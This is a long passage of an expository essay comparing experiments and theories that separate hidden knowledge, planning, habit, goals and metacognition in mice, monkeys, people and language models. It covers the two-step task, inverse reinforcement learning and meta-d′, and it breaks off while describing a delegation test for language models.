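The researchers also used light to silence the auditory cortex during rewarded trials, then tested the mice in probe trials with the light off. The mice took much longer to learn the task. Because the auditory cortex was working normally during the tests, an inability to use it at that moment cannot explain the delay. The mice may still have heard the tones less clearly during training and so had less to learn from. The experiment shows that the auditory cortex contributes to learning the task, but it is weaker evidence that the cortex stores what the mouse has learned. Once the mice had mastered the task, the auditory cortex was no longer involved.

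Kuchibhotla says that the recordings allowed the team to tell whether a mouse was making a mistake or "just wanted to give the other option a shot". The first half of this is easier to accept than the second. If the brain activity shows that the mouse has learned the rule, then its errors are not due to ignorance. But an impulsive mouse would also know the rule and break it, so calling the errors experiments takes further evidence. (Whether a mouse has any sense of what it knows is another question again, and takes different tests.)

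### The same improvement in people

A study of people offers a rival explanation for the mouse results. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues, 2022), 60 volunteers looked at pictures of twelve unfamiliar objects, one at a time, and decided whether to press a button. Pressing earned them 2 cents for six of the objects and cost them 2 cents for the other six. If they did not press, they neither won nor lost anything and got no feedback. Five times during the task, the feedback stopped for 36 trials, and the volunteers had been told to carry on as before.

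As with the mice, the volunteers' d′ rose when the feedback stopped, by 0.47 on average. But the volunteers pressed less for both kinds of object, so hits fell by 8 percentage points and false alarms by 15.

Kurtenbach and colleagues did not want to rely on d′, because it has to be calculated over a run of trials, and while people are still learning, a later run will tend to look better than an earlier one. They instead modelled each choice using

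P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q + b)/τ)).

Q is the value the person has learned for the object, b is their general tendency to press regardless of the object, and τ, the "temperature", is how random their choices are. If removing feedback reveals knowledge people already had, their choices should follow Q more closely, so τ should fall. If it only makes them more cautious, b should fall instead.

They compared four versions of the model using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The version in which only b changed did best, with a median score of 557.9, followed by the versions in which neither changed (561.6), both changed (563.5) and only τ changed (566.9). The margins are not large, but when both were free to change, b still fell clearly and τ hardly moved.

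Caution can raise d′ without any change in what a person knows, even though d′ is supposed to be unaffected by a general tendency to respond. Suppose that (Q + b)/τ is 4 for a good object and 1 for a bad one that the person has not yet fully learned to avoid. The formula gives a 98% chance of pressing for the good object and 73% for the bad one. If caution lowers both values by 1, the chances become 95% and 50%, and d′ rises from about 1.5 to 1.7. The chance of pressing falls more for the bad object because it was on the steep part of the curve, while the good object was near the top, where a shift makes little difference. (d′ cancels out caution exactly only if the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and this formula assumes a slightly different shape.) Most of the volunteers began with a tendency to press for everything, so many of the bad objects would have passed through the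 steep part of the curve as people learned to avoid them.

Kurtenbach and colleagues conclude that the mice may have become more cautious too, rather than revealing latent knowledge. They point out that responding was the only way to get feedback in both tasks. Responding to a doubtful stimulus therefore has value only while feedback is available.

### Caution or hidden knowledge

In both accounts, the learned values stay the same when the reward disappears, and only their effect on action changes. The accounts differ on whether the animal becomes less willing to respond in general or better at holding back after the foil.

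General caution does not easily explain the size of the effect in the mice. Under the formula from the human study, a drop in b large enough to cut false alarms from 81% to 19% would also have cut hits from 96% to about 57%, but the mice still had 93% hits. The mice may, however, have missed the odd target through inattention. If so, 96% was as high as hits could go, the mice's urge to lick was much stronger than it looked, and greater caution might have barely reduced hits. This explanation is harder to apply to the rats. They spent only 61% of the time after the food signal at the food cup, far below a ceiling, and that figure did not fall when the food stopped.

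The human study by Kurtenbach and colleagues compared changes in τ and b. It did not test the explanation that Kuchibhotla and colleagues favour, which is that removing the reward strengthens only the signal to hold back. A model with this change had already given the best fit to their animals' behaviour. A change in the overall sensitivity of choices, which is close to a change in τ, fitted poorly. A general shift in threshold did better but still could not match the learning curves both with and without reward. Fitting all the models to both sets of data would be an obvious next step and would take little effort.

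New experiments could separate the accounts more clearly. Kurtenbach and colleagues predict that the improvement will vanish if people see the outcomes of both options, because they will no longer need to press to find out. They also expect performance to get worse without feedback in a task that favours holding back. If the improvement persisted in tasks like these, general caution could not explain it.

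A mouse could also choose between two tubes, licking the left one after one tone and the right one after a second tone. A more cautious mouse would lick less often, but would have no reason to pick the correct tube more often when it did.

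## Planning or habit: different mechanisms that produce the same choices

A rat that runs straight to its food may be using something like a map, or it may be repeating turns that have worked before. Researchers now usually describe this as the difference between model-based and model-free choice. A model-based chooser uses what it knows about the structure of the task to work out where each option will lead. A model-free chooser repeats whatever brought a reward before. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) gives the example of driving to work. A model-based driver knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street, the fastest route, while a model-free driver has learned only that turning left is good.

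The traditional test for animals is to spoil a reward. An experimenter trains a rat to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another, then pairs one of the flavours with illness. The rat then returns to the levers, which no longer deliver pellets. A model-based rat avoids the lever that used to deliver the spoiled flavour, while a model-free rat keeps pressing both because pressing a lever has never turned out badly. However, the test yields only a few informative trials.

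### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game that keeps providing evidence of this kind. The player first chooses between two symbols, left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the player picks may pay out. The chances of a payout drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning, but the odds of reaching each screen from left or right never change.

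Suppose the player chooses left, lands on the blue screen, which is unusual after that choice, and wins. Suppose the player valued everything at 0.5 beforehand and moves an estimate halfway towards each new result.

A model-free player credits the first choice. Left rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while right stays at 0.5, so the player tends to choose left again. A model-based player credits the symbol on the blue screen, which is now worth 0.75, and then works out the best way to get back there:

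left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

The model-based player tends to switch to right. If the blue screen had paid nothing, the model-free player would have tended to leave left and the model-based player to stay with it. After the usual transition, both players react the same way. So a model-free player's tendency to repeat the first choice should depend only on whether it led to a reward, whereas a model-based player's should depend on the combination of reward and transition.

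Seventeen adults played 201 rounds each, and as a group they showed both patterns. Reward made 14 of them more likely to repeat their first choice, and 10 showed the model-based combination, including 7 who showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model, in which the value of each first choice is

Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free).

The median w was 0.39. This is the weight on model-based values in every choice, not the share of rounds on which people planned. Brain scans suggested that the two systems are not fully separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based.

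The task became very popular, and researchers have used it to study topics including obsessive-compulsive disorder and gambling. All of this work assumes that people's choice patterns show whether they are planning or acting out of habit.

### Habits that look like planning

Planning gives almost no advantage in this game. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated both kinds of player, and the model-based one won 55.7% of rounds while the model-free one won 55.8%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off*, found the same result across a wide range of settings. They also built a version in which planning does give an advantage, and people planned more when they played it.

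Animals tolerate unrewarded effort less than people do, so Akam and colleagues studied a simpler game with clearer rewards. The first choice leads to its usual screen 80% of the time, and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 rounds. In this version, planning earns a reward in 64.9% of rounds, compared with 59.4% for the simple model-free strategy.

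In this version, however, the model-free player also shows the model-based signature, although it ignores the transitions. Suppose pink is currently the better screen. A player who chooses left has an 80% chance of getting either a reward after the usual transition or no reward after a rare one. A player who chooses right has a 20% chance. A planner repeats its choice after these outcomes, but they mostly follow the better choice, which a model-free player already favours and would probably have repeated anyway. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the false signature disappears if the analysis also accounts for whether the choice was the better one.

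Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, traced the problem to the unequal payouts. In their simulations, it appeared when one screen paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and disappeared when both paid out 50% of the time. Payouts that change too slowly also cause it, because one screen then stays better for a long time.

Small changes to the game can alter the planner's pattern too. If both screens pay 80% of the time, a planner values each at about 0.8. With the same halfway rule, a win raises that value by only 0.1, but a loss lowers it by 0.4. The larger effect of losses counts against the first choice after the usual transition and in its favour after a rare one. Averaged over wins and losses, the planner is therefore less likely to repeat a choice that led where it usually leads than one that led somewhere rare, unlike in the original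 game.

A better analysis can deal with these problems. Akam and colleagues also describe model-free strategies that are harder to catch. The simplest, "reward-as-cue", treats the result of the last round as a signal for what to do next:

| Last round | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward on pink | Left |
| Reward on blue | Right |
| No reward on pink | Right |
| No reward on blue | Left |

In the earlier round, the player chooses left, lands on blue and wins. The table gives "right", so the player switches, as a planner would, but nothing in the table represents where choosing right leads.

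A player can learn the table by trial and error. In the simplified game, after a reward on blue, there is an 80% chance that blue is currently the better screen (ignoring the occasional swap). Choosing right next wins about 61% of the time, and choosing left about 39%. The player only has to notice that right tends to win after a reward on blue, much as a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on. The table stays correct when the screens swap, so the player never has to revise it.

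This strategy can be told apart from planning because it uses only the last round. Suppose a player wins twice on blue and then loses there once. The table gives left, but a planner still remembers the wins and may well choose right.

A strategy that Akam and colleagues call "latent-state" does not have this weakness. It keeps estimating which screen is currently better and has a fixed choice for each. One reward on blue raises the estimated probability that blue is better from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A loss then brings it back to 80%, so the player still chooses right. In the simulations, this strategy won about as often as planning, and its choices followed the same pattern over many rounds. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two strategies apart by fitting models to the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated rounds for each, and real data are scarcer and messier.

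Akam and colleagues doubt that such shortcuts explain most of the results with people, who usually play about 200 rounds after hearing how the game works. The risk is greater with animals, which may play thousands of rounds and have plenty of time to learn the shortcuts. The latent-state strategy is arguably partly model-based, since it includes some knowledge of how the game works, but it doesn't predict where an action will lead, which is the feature Akam and colleagues use to define planning.

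### Planning that looks like habit

Planning can also look like habit. A player might plan a whole sequence, such as "left, then the top symbol", and carry it out without checking which screen appears. If the sequence wins, the player will tend to repeat it, even after a rare transition. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that such planning could explain the apparent habits in the original game.

Morris and Cushman point out that planned sequences can look like model-free choice only if the player thinks of every win as the same result. They replaced wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5, which makes it natural to keep track of where each score came from. With these scores, planned sequences should no longer look like model-free choice. In two experiments, people still showed signs of model-free choice, as well as signs of planned sequences.

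A planner may also misunderstand the game. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task*, simulated planners that learned quickly after the usual transition (a rate of 0.8) and slowly after a rare one (0.2), as a player might if they thought rare transitions were flukes. If both screens start with a value of 0.5, a win after the usual transition adds 0.4 to the value of the screen the player was aiming for, but a win after a rare transition adds only 0.1 to the value of the other screen. On average, then, winning makes the player more likely to repeat the first choice. The standard analysis classed these planners as partly model-free, though they had no model-free component.

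Feher da Silva and Hare set out to study habits, according to a later blog post also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, but some of their volunteers' choices fitted neither kind of learning. They suspected a misunderstanding and replaced the abstract instructions with a story. In one version, the player is a musician who flies by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays for genies, and the story explains why the carpet sometimes goes to the wrong mountain. The median w was 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with a similar one about spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment. The published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), concludes that well-instructed people show little if any simple model-free influence.

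That may be too strong, because the two story groups had only 45 people between them. A larger replication, in which 59 students heard the carpet story, again found a mixture, even after the researchers excluded students who failed questions about the rules. Keeping the symbols in fixed positions on the screen also strengthened the model-free pattern, as one would expect if the pattern came partly from real habits of movement.

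Still, instructions clearly matter. Medical Xpress (2022) reports an experiment in which 200 people had to work out a similar puzzle for themselves. Only a small minority became model-based, even after long practice, and explaining the rules then made a clear difference. *When models matter*, by Held, Lesage and colleagues, found that people planned more after practising in conditions that made planning more useful. A person's measured w therefore varies with the instructions and the rewards, and it also depends on the researchers' assumption that the person understood the game as they did.

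### Better tasks and brain recordings

Shortcuts like the reward-as-cue table work because each first choice always has the same usual destination. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues, 2021) removed this regularity by training 17 mice on a version of the task in which the two choices occasionally swapped their usual destinations. A rule such as "after a reward on the left, choose the top" then fails about half the time. A planner can cope by learning the new destinations. A mouse could in principle still use a fixed table, but it would have to track both which side was yielding rewards and which choice usually led there.

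The mice behaved very differently when the destinations could swap, which suggests that they used a different strategy when the destinations were fixed. The model that best fitted their choices combined planning, model-free learning, forgetting and a tendency to repeat past choices.

The researchers also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and found activity that predicted both where a choice would lead and whether it would turn out well. When they silenced the region with light, the mice became worse at using the transitions they had seen to guide their next choices, but rewards still reinforced actions as before. This is stronger evidence for a separate planning process than the choices alone could provide.

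Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, kept the destinations fixed and looked for a difference in the brain instead. Their 18 mice completed 181,323 trials, choosing left or right to reach an upper or lower port that might deliver a reward. Neither the usual model-based strategy nor the latent-state strategy matched these choices at first, because both give wins and losses equal weight and the mice responded mainly to wins. Both fitted well after the researchers adjusted them to allow for this, and the mice's behaviour alone could not show which one they were using.

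After a reward at the upper port, a model-based learner raises its estimate for that port but leaves its estimate for the lower port unchanged. A mouse using the latent-state strategy tracks which port is currently better, so it should also lower its estimate for the lower port. Dopamine activity rises when an animal reaches a place it expects to be rewarding. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response to the lower port on the next trial was smaller, as the latent-state strategy predicts.

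The recordings rule out a planner that learns about each port separately. They are weaker evidence that the first choice is a habit, because a planner could also know that one port gets worse when the other gets better. However, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built an artificial network that reproduced the main findings without looking ahead, so planning is not necessary to explain them.

Stimulating dopamine neurons just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Stimulating them when the result arrived had no detectable effect on the next choice, although real rewards did. This is probably because a reward gives the mouse information about which port is better, while a burst of dopamine does not.

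These experiments compare only a few strategies, which may not include the one people use. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalysed four human datasets using a model in which people also choose options to learn about them. This model fitted two of the datasets better than the usual hybrid model did, and the other two about equally well.

### Moore's sealed machines

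The two-step task is an example of a problem that mathematicians and psychologists have studied in general terms. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and watch its output but cannot open it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and that state and the button pressed together determine the next state.

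Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the experimenter does not know how many states it might have. After an experiment of k button presses, we can design a second machine that counts the presses and behaves exactly like the first until press k, then differently. Counting requires more states, but still a finite number. A longer experiment would distinguish these two machines, but we could then design another machine that counts to the end of that experiment before behaving differently.

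If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will establish how the machine will behave from then on. It will not reveal everything about the machine's internal structure, because a machine with duplicate states can be weakly equivalent to a smaller one, meaning that the two always behave in the same way.

Moore also showed that testing a machine can destroy the evidence of what state it was in. Four states are enough:

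| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | On | 2 | 2 |

For any two of these states, some test can tell them apart. Button 0, for example, turns the light on from state 1 but not from state 2. But suppose the machine starts in state 1 and the experimenter does not know this. Pressing 0 first would send the machine to the same state whether it started in 1 or 3, so no later test could show which it was. Pressing 1 first would likewise make starting states 1 and 2 indistinguishable. An experimenter with two identical machines could try one button on each. Psychologists seldom have this option, because answering one question can change how a person would answer another.

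### Anderson on mental images

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people think with mental pictures or with something like written descriptions. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people drawings of two objects at different angles and asked whether the objects were the same shape. The greater the angle between them, the longer people took. This would happen if people turned a picture in their heads, but it would also happen if they stored a description of the object and updated the angles in it a few degrees at a time.

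The psychologist John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that this problem is general. A theory of how someone answers a question has to specify how the person represents the information and what process operates on it. If we change the representation, we can usually change the process so that the theory still predicts the same behaviour.

For example, one calculator stores 8 and 4 and multiplies them to get 32. Another stores each number as an exponent of 2, so 8 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 2. It adds these to get 5 and reports 2⁵, which is also 32. The two calculators represent numbers differently and use different operations, but they always give the same answer.

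For the general proof, let E turn a question into an internal representation, T process it, and D turn the result into an answer. The answer is then D(T(E(question))). Let f translate every representation in the first system into one in a rival system without losing any distinctions, so that f⁻¹ can translate it back. The rival represents the question as f(E(question)). Its process applies f⁻¹, then T, then f, and its last step applies f⁻¹, then D. Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so both systems give the same answer.

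The argument requires that both representations preserve the same distinctions and that the system could compute a translation between them. If a picture contained details that a description left out, a question about those details might distinguish the two.

Pylyshyn objected that Anderson's method for building a rival theory may just hide the original theory inside the rival. The rival would have to translate its representations into the original theory's, run the original process and translate the result back, which ought to take longer. Anderson held that a rival could be made to match the response times too, but it may then need delays added only for that purpose. Response times therefore count against some rivals, provided we have independent grounds for how long each step should take. Anderson accepted that physiological evidence might decide between the theories when behaviour could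 not.

### Goals and errors

Knowing how a person chooses does not tell us what the person wants. A player who repeats left after a rare transition may want to win money but plan badly, or may enjoy pressing left and be choosing perfectly for that goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) to find out whether a machine could learn people's goals by watching them.

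We can divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including any biases. Even if we know what a person would do in every situation, we can explain that behaviour with any goal by choosing a suitable planner. A person who always loses at chess could be a bad player who wants to win or an excellent one who wants to lose.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the explanation, and show that this does not solve the problem. Consider three absurd explanations:

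- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they plan perfectly.
- Their only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they always choose the worst option.
- They have no goals, and their planner produces these actions regardless.

Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of program. The true explanation must also contain enough information to produce the behaviour, since we could run its planner on its goal and see what came out. So the shortest description of the behaviour can be only slightly longer than the true explanation, and the absurd explanations are only slightly longer than that. In symbols, if K is the length of the shortest program,

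K(absurd) ≤ K(behaviour) + c₁ ≤ K(true) + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on the person. A preference for short programs therefore cannot count heavily against the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann think it will usually favour them, because the true explanation also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

The proof allows any planner at all, and its constants depend on the programming language. One could reasonably require a good explanation to use the same planner for many people. That would rule out a separate planner for each person's quirks, but not the theory that everyone wants the opposite of what we think and is very bad at getting it.

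Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a preference and what as an error. We might assume that when people calmly regret a choice, it was probably a mistake. Most of us make such assumptions about one another all the time, but the theorem shows that they do not come from the behaviour itself. Brain recordings would not entirely remove the need for them. A recording might show that a habit produced a choice, but we would still have to decide whether the person was better off without the habit.

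### How much the rivals can be narrowed

Once we assume something about how people plan, behaviour can reveal a good deal about their goals. Recent work tries to say exactly how much, under the name of partial identifiability. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), assume a planner who usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, with small mistakes more common than large ones. If we know how error-prone the planner is, every goal that fits the behaviour has the form

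r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

This version is for one particular level of error. Here r is the reward the person gets from action a in situation s, π is how often they choose it, P is the chance that it leads to situation s′, and γ is how much they care about the future. The remaining term, v, can be any function of the situation, so infinitely many goals would produce the same behaviour. But this set is still much smaller than Armstrong and Mindermann's, which includes every possible goal.

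Suppose a path forks left to a park and right to some shops, and someone goes left 88% of the time. They may like the left path itself or the park. If x is how much more they enjoy the left path than the right, and y is how much more they enjoy the park than the shops, 88% corresponds to x + y = 2. Watching them for another year would measure this sum more precisely but would not separate x from y.

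If the council reroutes the paths so that left leads to the shops, the left path now offers x − y. If the walker then starts choosing each path half the time, x − y = 0, so x and y must both be 1. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that watching the same person in two environments whose transitions differ enough can determine their goal, except for a constant that affects every option equally. Akam and colleagues used much the same method with their mice, swapping the destinations to separate planning from a fixed rule.

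Suppose the left path used to lead to the park and now leads to the shops. Seeing which path a walker takes can help distinguish planning from habit only if the walker knows about the change. Even then, someone who keeps taking the left path may love the path itself, or may be trying to get to the park and turning left out of habit. An observer who assumes the wrong explanation can badly misjudge the walker's goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors in the assumptions about how someone chooses actions can lead to large errors in the inferred goal.

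Not every ambiguity matters, however. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares the uncertainty that different kinds of data leave with what a particular use requires. We need only x + y to predict the walker's choices while the paths stay as they are, but we need x and y separately to plan a new path for them. Telling the walker where the paths now lead before watching what they do would probably help us separate the two values.

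## Knowing what one knows: tests on animals and language models

A walker who stops at a fork to look at a map may have noticed that they do not remember the way, or they may look at the map at every fork because they have gone wrong at forks before. Someone watching from a distance could not tell whether the walker was checking their own memory or reacting to the path.

Mineault and colleagues count metacognition as cognitive dark matter partly because people mostly do it in private, so it leaves few traces in the text that AI systems learn from. They divide it into self-assessment (knowing what one can and cannot do), task monitoring (tracking progress against expectations) and meta-reasoning (choosing a strategy for a new task). The best-known tests on animals and language models deal with self-assessment, because a subject that doubts its answer can respond in a measurable way, such as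 by skipping the question.

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the psychologist Robert Hampton distinguishes private from public ways of judging what one knows. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of a certain book, you have to search your memory, and nobody else can do that for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about your profession, you can say yes without searching your memory, and the friend could have predicted your success about as well. Hampton calls both metacognition because both lead to sensible decisions. The dispute about animals is over whether any use the private kind.

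### Monkeys that turn down a memory test

In an experiment Hampton published in 2001, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and had to pick it out again after a delay. Hampton lengthened the delay until they were often, but far from always, right. On some trials, the monkeys could choose at the end of the delay whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining the test always earned a less attractive one. On other trials, they had to take the test.

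The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they were forced to take. To see why this comparison matters, suppose a monkey remembers the picture on half the trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. On forced tests it will be right 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the time. If it declines tests at random, it will also be right on 62.5% of those it accepts. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will be right on all of them. (The numbers are invented.)

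The monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared, so they could not base the decision on their reactions to the pictures. This rules out two simpler explanations for why they declined. Monkeys that do not know the answer tend to look back and forth between the pictures, so they could learn that this hesitation usually comes before a wrong answer and decline whenever they hesitate. Or touching a picture and pressing the "decline" button could be competing responses, and a monkey with no strong urge to touch any picture may press the button simply because nothing else attracts it.

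Hampton also ran some trials with no picture at the start, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. They also declined more often after long delays than after short ones. Tracking elapsed time could explain the second result, but the monkeys applied the response to the new conditions without relearning it, and they saw new pictures every day.

Another possible explanation is that a monkey recognises from its posture or general arousal that it has been inattentive, and has learned that inattention goes with failure. But this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing the picture is what makes the monkey attentive. Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were probably consulting their memories. Even so, a monkey may detect only that a memory is present, without bringing the picture to mind.

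### Two explanations of the same graph

Other experiments give the animal a difficult question and the chance to decline it at the same time. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a macaque called Murph who judged whether a box of dots on a screen was sparse or dense. There were 60 levels of density, and the first 30 counted as sparse. Murph got food for a right answer and a pause for a wrong one. A third response, "uncertain", just brought up the next trial. Over about 3,000 trials, he used it mostly near the boundary between sparse and dense, where mistakes were most likely. People given such tasks often show the same pattern, and they say they chose "uncertain" because they felt unsure.

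An associative explanation doesn't require any feeling of doubt. Answering "sparse" or "dense" has often led to a pause when the box was near the boundary, so the tendency to give either answer weakens there. The "uncertain" response always has the same mild consequence, so its strength stays constant. If Murph always makes whichever response is strongest, that response will be "uncertain" near the boundary.

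Smith and colleagues built an associative model of this kind with two adjustable numbers, one for how quickly the tendencies weaken and one for the strength of the third response. They also built a self-monitoring model with two adjustable numbers, in which Murph answers "sparse" if the box seems to be below level 27.1, "dense" if it seems to be above 34.2, and "uncertain" in between. Across the 180 proportions in Murph's data (three responses at 60 levels), the associative model was off by an average of 1.9 percentage points and the self-monitoring model by 1.4.

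When Smith and colleagues fitted the second model to the predictions of the first, the average difference was only 0.13 points. The fit was close because in both models Murph declines whenever the box seems to fall within a band around the boundary. One model sets the edges of the band directly, while the other sets a threshold that widens the band as it rises. The two models are weakly equivalent for practical purposes, so more trials of the same kind would never favour one psychological explanation over the other. Smith and colleagues rightly object that editors and reviewers have nonetheless treated a good fit by an associative model as grounds for rejecting a metacognitive interpretation.

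However, their result concerns how an animal performs after training. Associative theories also include claims about how the animal learned to perform that way, and experimenters can test those claims by changing what it has a chance to learn.

### Removing the cues

The first animal experiment on metacognition, published in 1995, tested a dolphin. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, and it could press a third to exchange the trial for an easy one. It used the third paddle mainly for tones just below 2,100 Hz. It may have been judging its own uncertainty, but it could also have learned that those tones seldom earned a reward, and experiments need to control for this. Hampton proposes moving the whole task to a higher range, such as 2,200 to 3,100 Hz. A dolphin that judges its own uncertainty should immediately start using the third paddle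 for tones near the new boundary, whereas one that has learned to avoid certain tones would first have to learn which new ones to avoid.

Researchers have made such changes in tests on monkeys by switching to new pictures or a different task, using memory tests in which nothing on the screen shows how hard the question is, and removing any reward for declining. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, went further by withholding feedback until the end of each block of trials and then giving it in a different order, so that a monkey could no longer tell which answer had earned which reward. Monkeys and people still declined the hardest trials, including when the task changed.

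Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that even this does not require self-monitoring. A simple model that learns from rewards reproduced the main findings, along with several others that researchers had cited against associative theories. Late feedback makes it harder to learn which responses are rewarded, but a monkey could still learn this over thousands of trials, because blocks in which it happens to attempt more of the hard trials tend to end with fewer rewards.

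Smith and colleagues reply that associative theorists keep changing the cue that is supposed to explain the behaviour, from the stimulus to the history of rewards to the animal's hesitation. A single ability to detect uncertainty, they argue, would cover all these cases. They also think it odd to explain the same graph by metacognition in people and by conditioning in monkeys. The first point has some force, but the second is in tension with their own demonstration that quite different mental processes can produce the same graph.

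Evidence that an animal's confidence can vary independently of its skill is more persuasive. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, cites an experiment in which a simultaneous second task disrupted monkeys' "uncertain" responses more than their judgements about the dots. It is not obvious why this would happen if responding "uncertain" were just another learned reaction to the dots. In another experiment, high-contrast pictures made monkeys more confident without making them more accurate.

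Brain damage can also separate knowing something from knowing that one knows it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews several studies in which monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, still knew things but behaved as though they did not.

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. The evidence for capuchin monkeys is unclear, and that for pigeons is weak. They also note that people may rely on outward cues when judging what they know. Disqualifying an animal for using such cues may therefore hold it to a stricter standard than we apply to ourselves. An animal can also be uncertain, and act on it, without knowing that it is uncertain, and no pattern of declined tests has yet settled whether animals have that knowledge.

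### Separating accuracy from insight

Researchers can ask people how sure they are after each answer, then measure their insight by how much more often they feel confident when they are right than when they are wrong. But this measure also depends on how good people are at the task, because those with little information have less to base their confidence on, however well they use it.

In 2012 the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ that deals with this problem. Ordinary d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the person's pattern of confidence if all the evidence behind their answers were also available to their judgements of confidence.

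Suppose people have to say whether a word was on a list they studied. How familiar a word feels varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is +1 for words on the list and −1 for other words, so d′ is 2. Ana says "yes" when familiarity is above 0 and feels confident when it is more than 1 away from 0.

For words on the list, Ana's impression is above 0 on 84% of trials and above +1 on 50%, so she is confident in 50/84, or 59%, of her right answers. Her impression is below 0 on 16% of trials and below −1 on 2.3%, so she is confident in about 14% of her wrong answers. By symmetry, she is confident in the same percentages of right and wrong answers for words that were not on the list.

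| Person | Answers correct | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 84% | 45% | 22% | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 69% | 45% | 22% | 1 | 1 |

Ben answers as accurately as Ana, but his confidence is less informative. It is only as informative as that of Cleo, who has much weaker evidence but perfect insight into it. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives 1 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 1 for Cleo, so Cleo has a worse memory than Ben but better insight. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if people notice a slip just after answering.

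Meta-d′ measures how much people's confidence reveals about their accuracy, but not where the confidence comes from. In one experiment that Hampton describes, monkeys answered a question and then bet a large or small number of tokens that they were right. They tended to bet more when they were right, even after the task changed from perception to memory. But slow answers tended to be wrong, and the monkeys tended to bet little after them. A monkey that had only learned to bet less after a slow answer could get a fairly high meta-d′ without consulting its memory.

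### Language models that can pass a question on

Language models pose an extra problem because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing about doubt. A model can produce "I'm not sure" where a person would probably have written it, whether or not anything inside the model registers uncertainty. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman therefore ignored models' statements about themselves and gave the models a version of the animal tests.

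In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, and the two try to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt includes an invented record of earlier rounds, from which the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science problems and 500 questions about obscure facts, with each set in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model had already answered all the questions on its own, which served the same purpose as the monkeys' forced tests.

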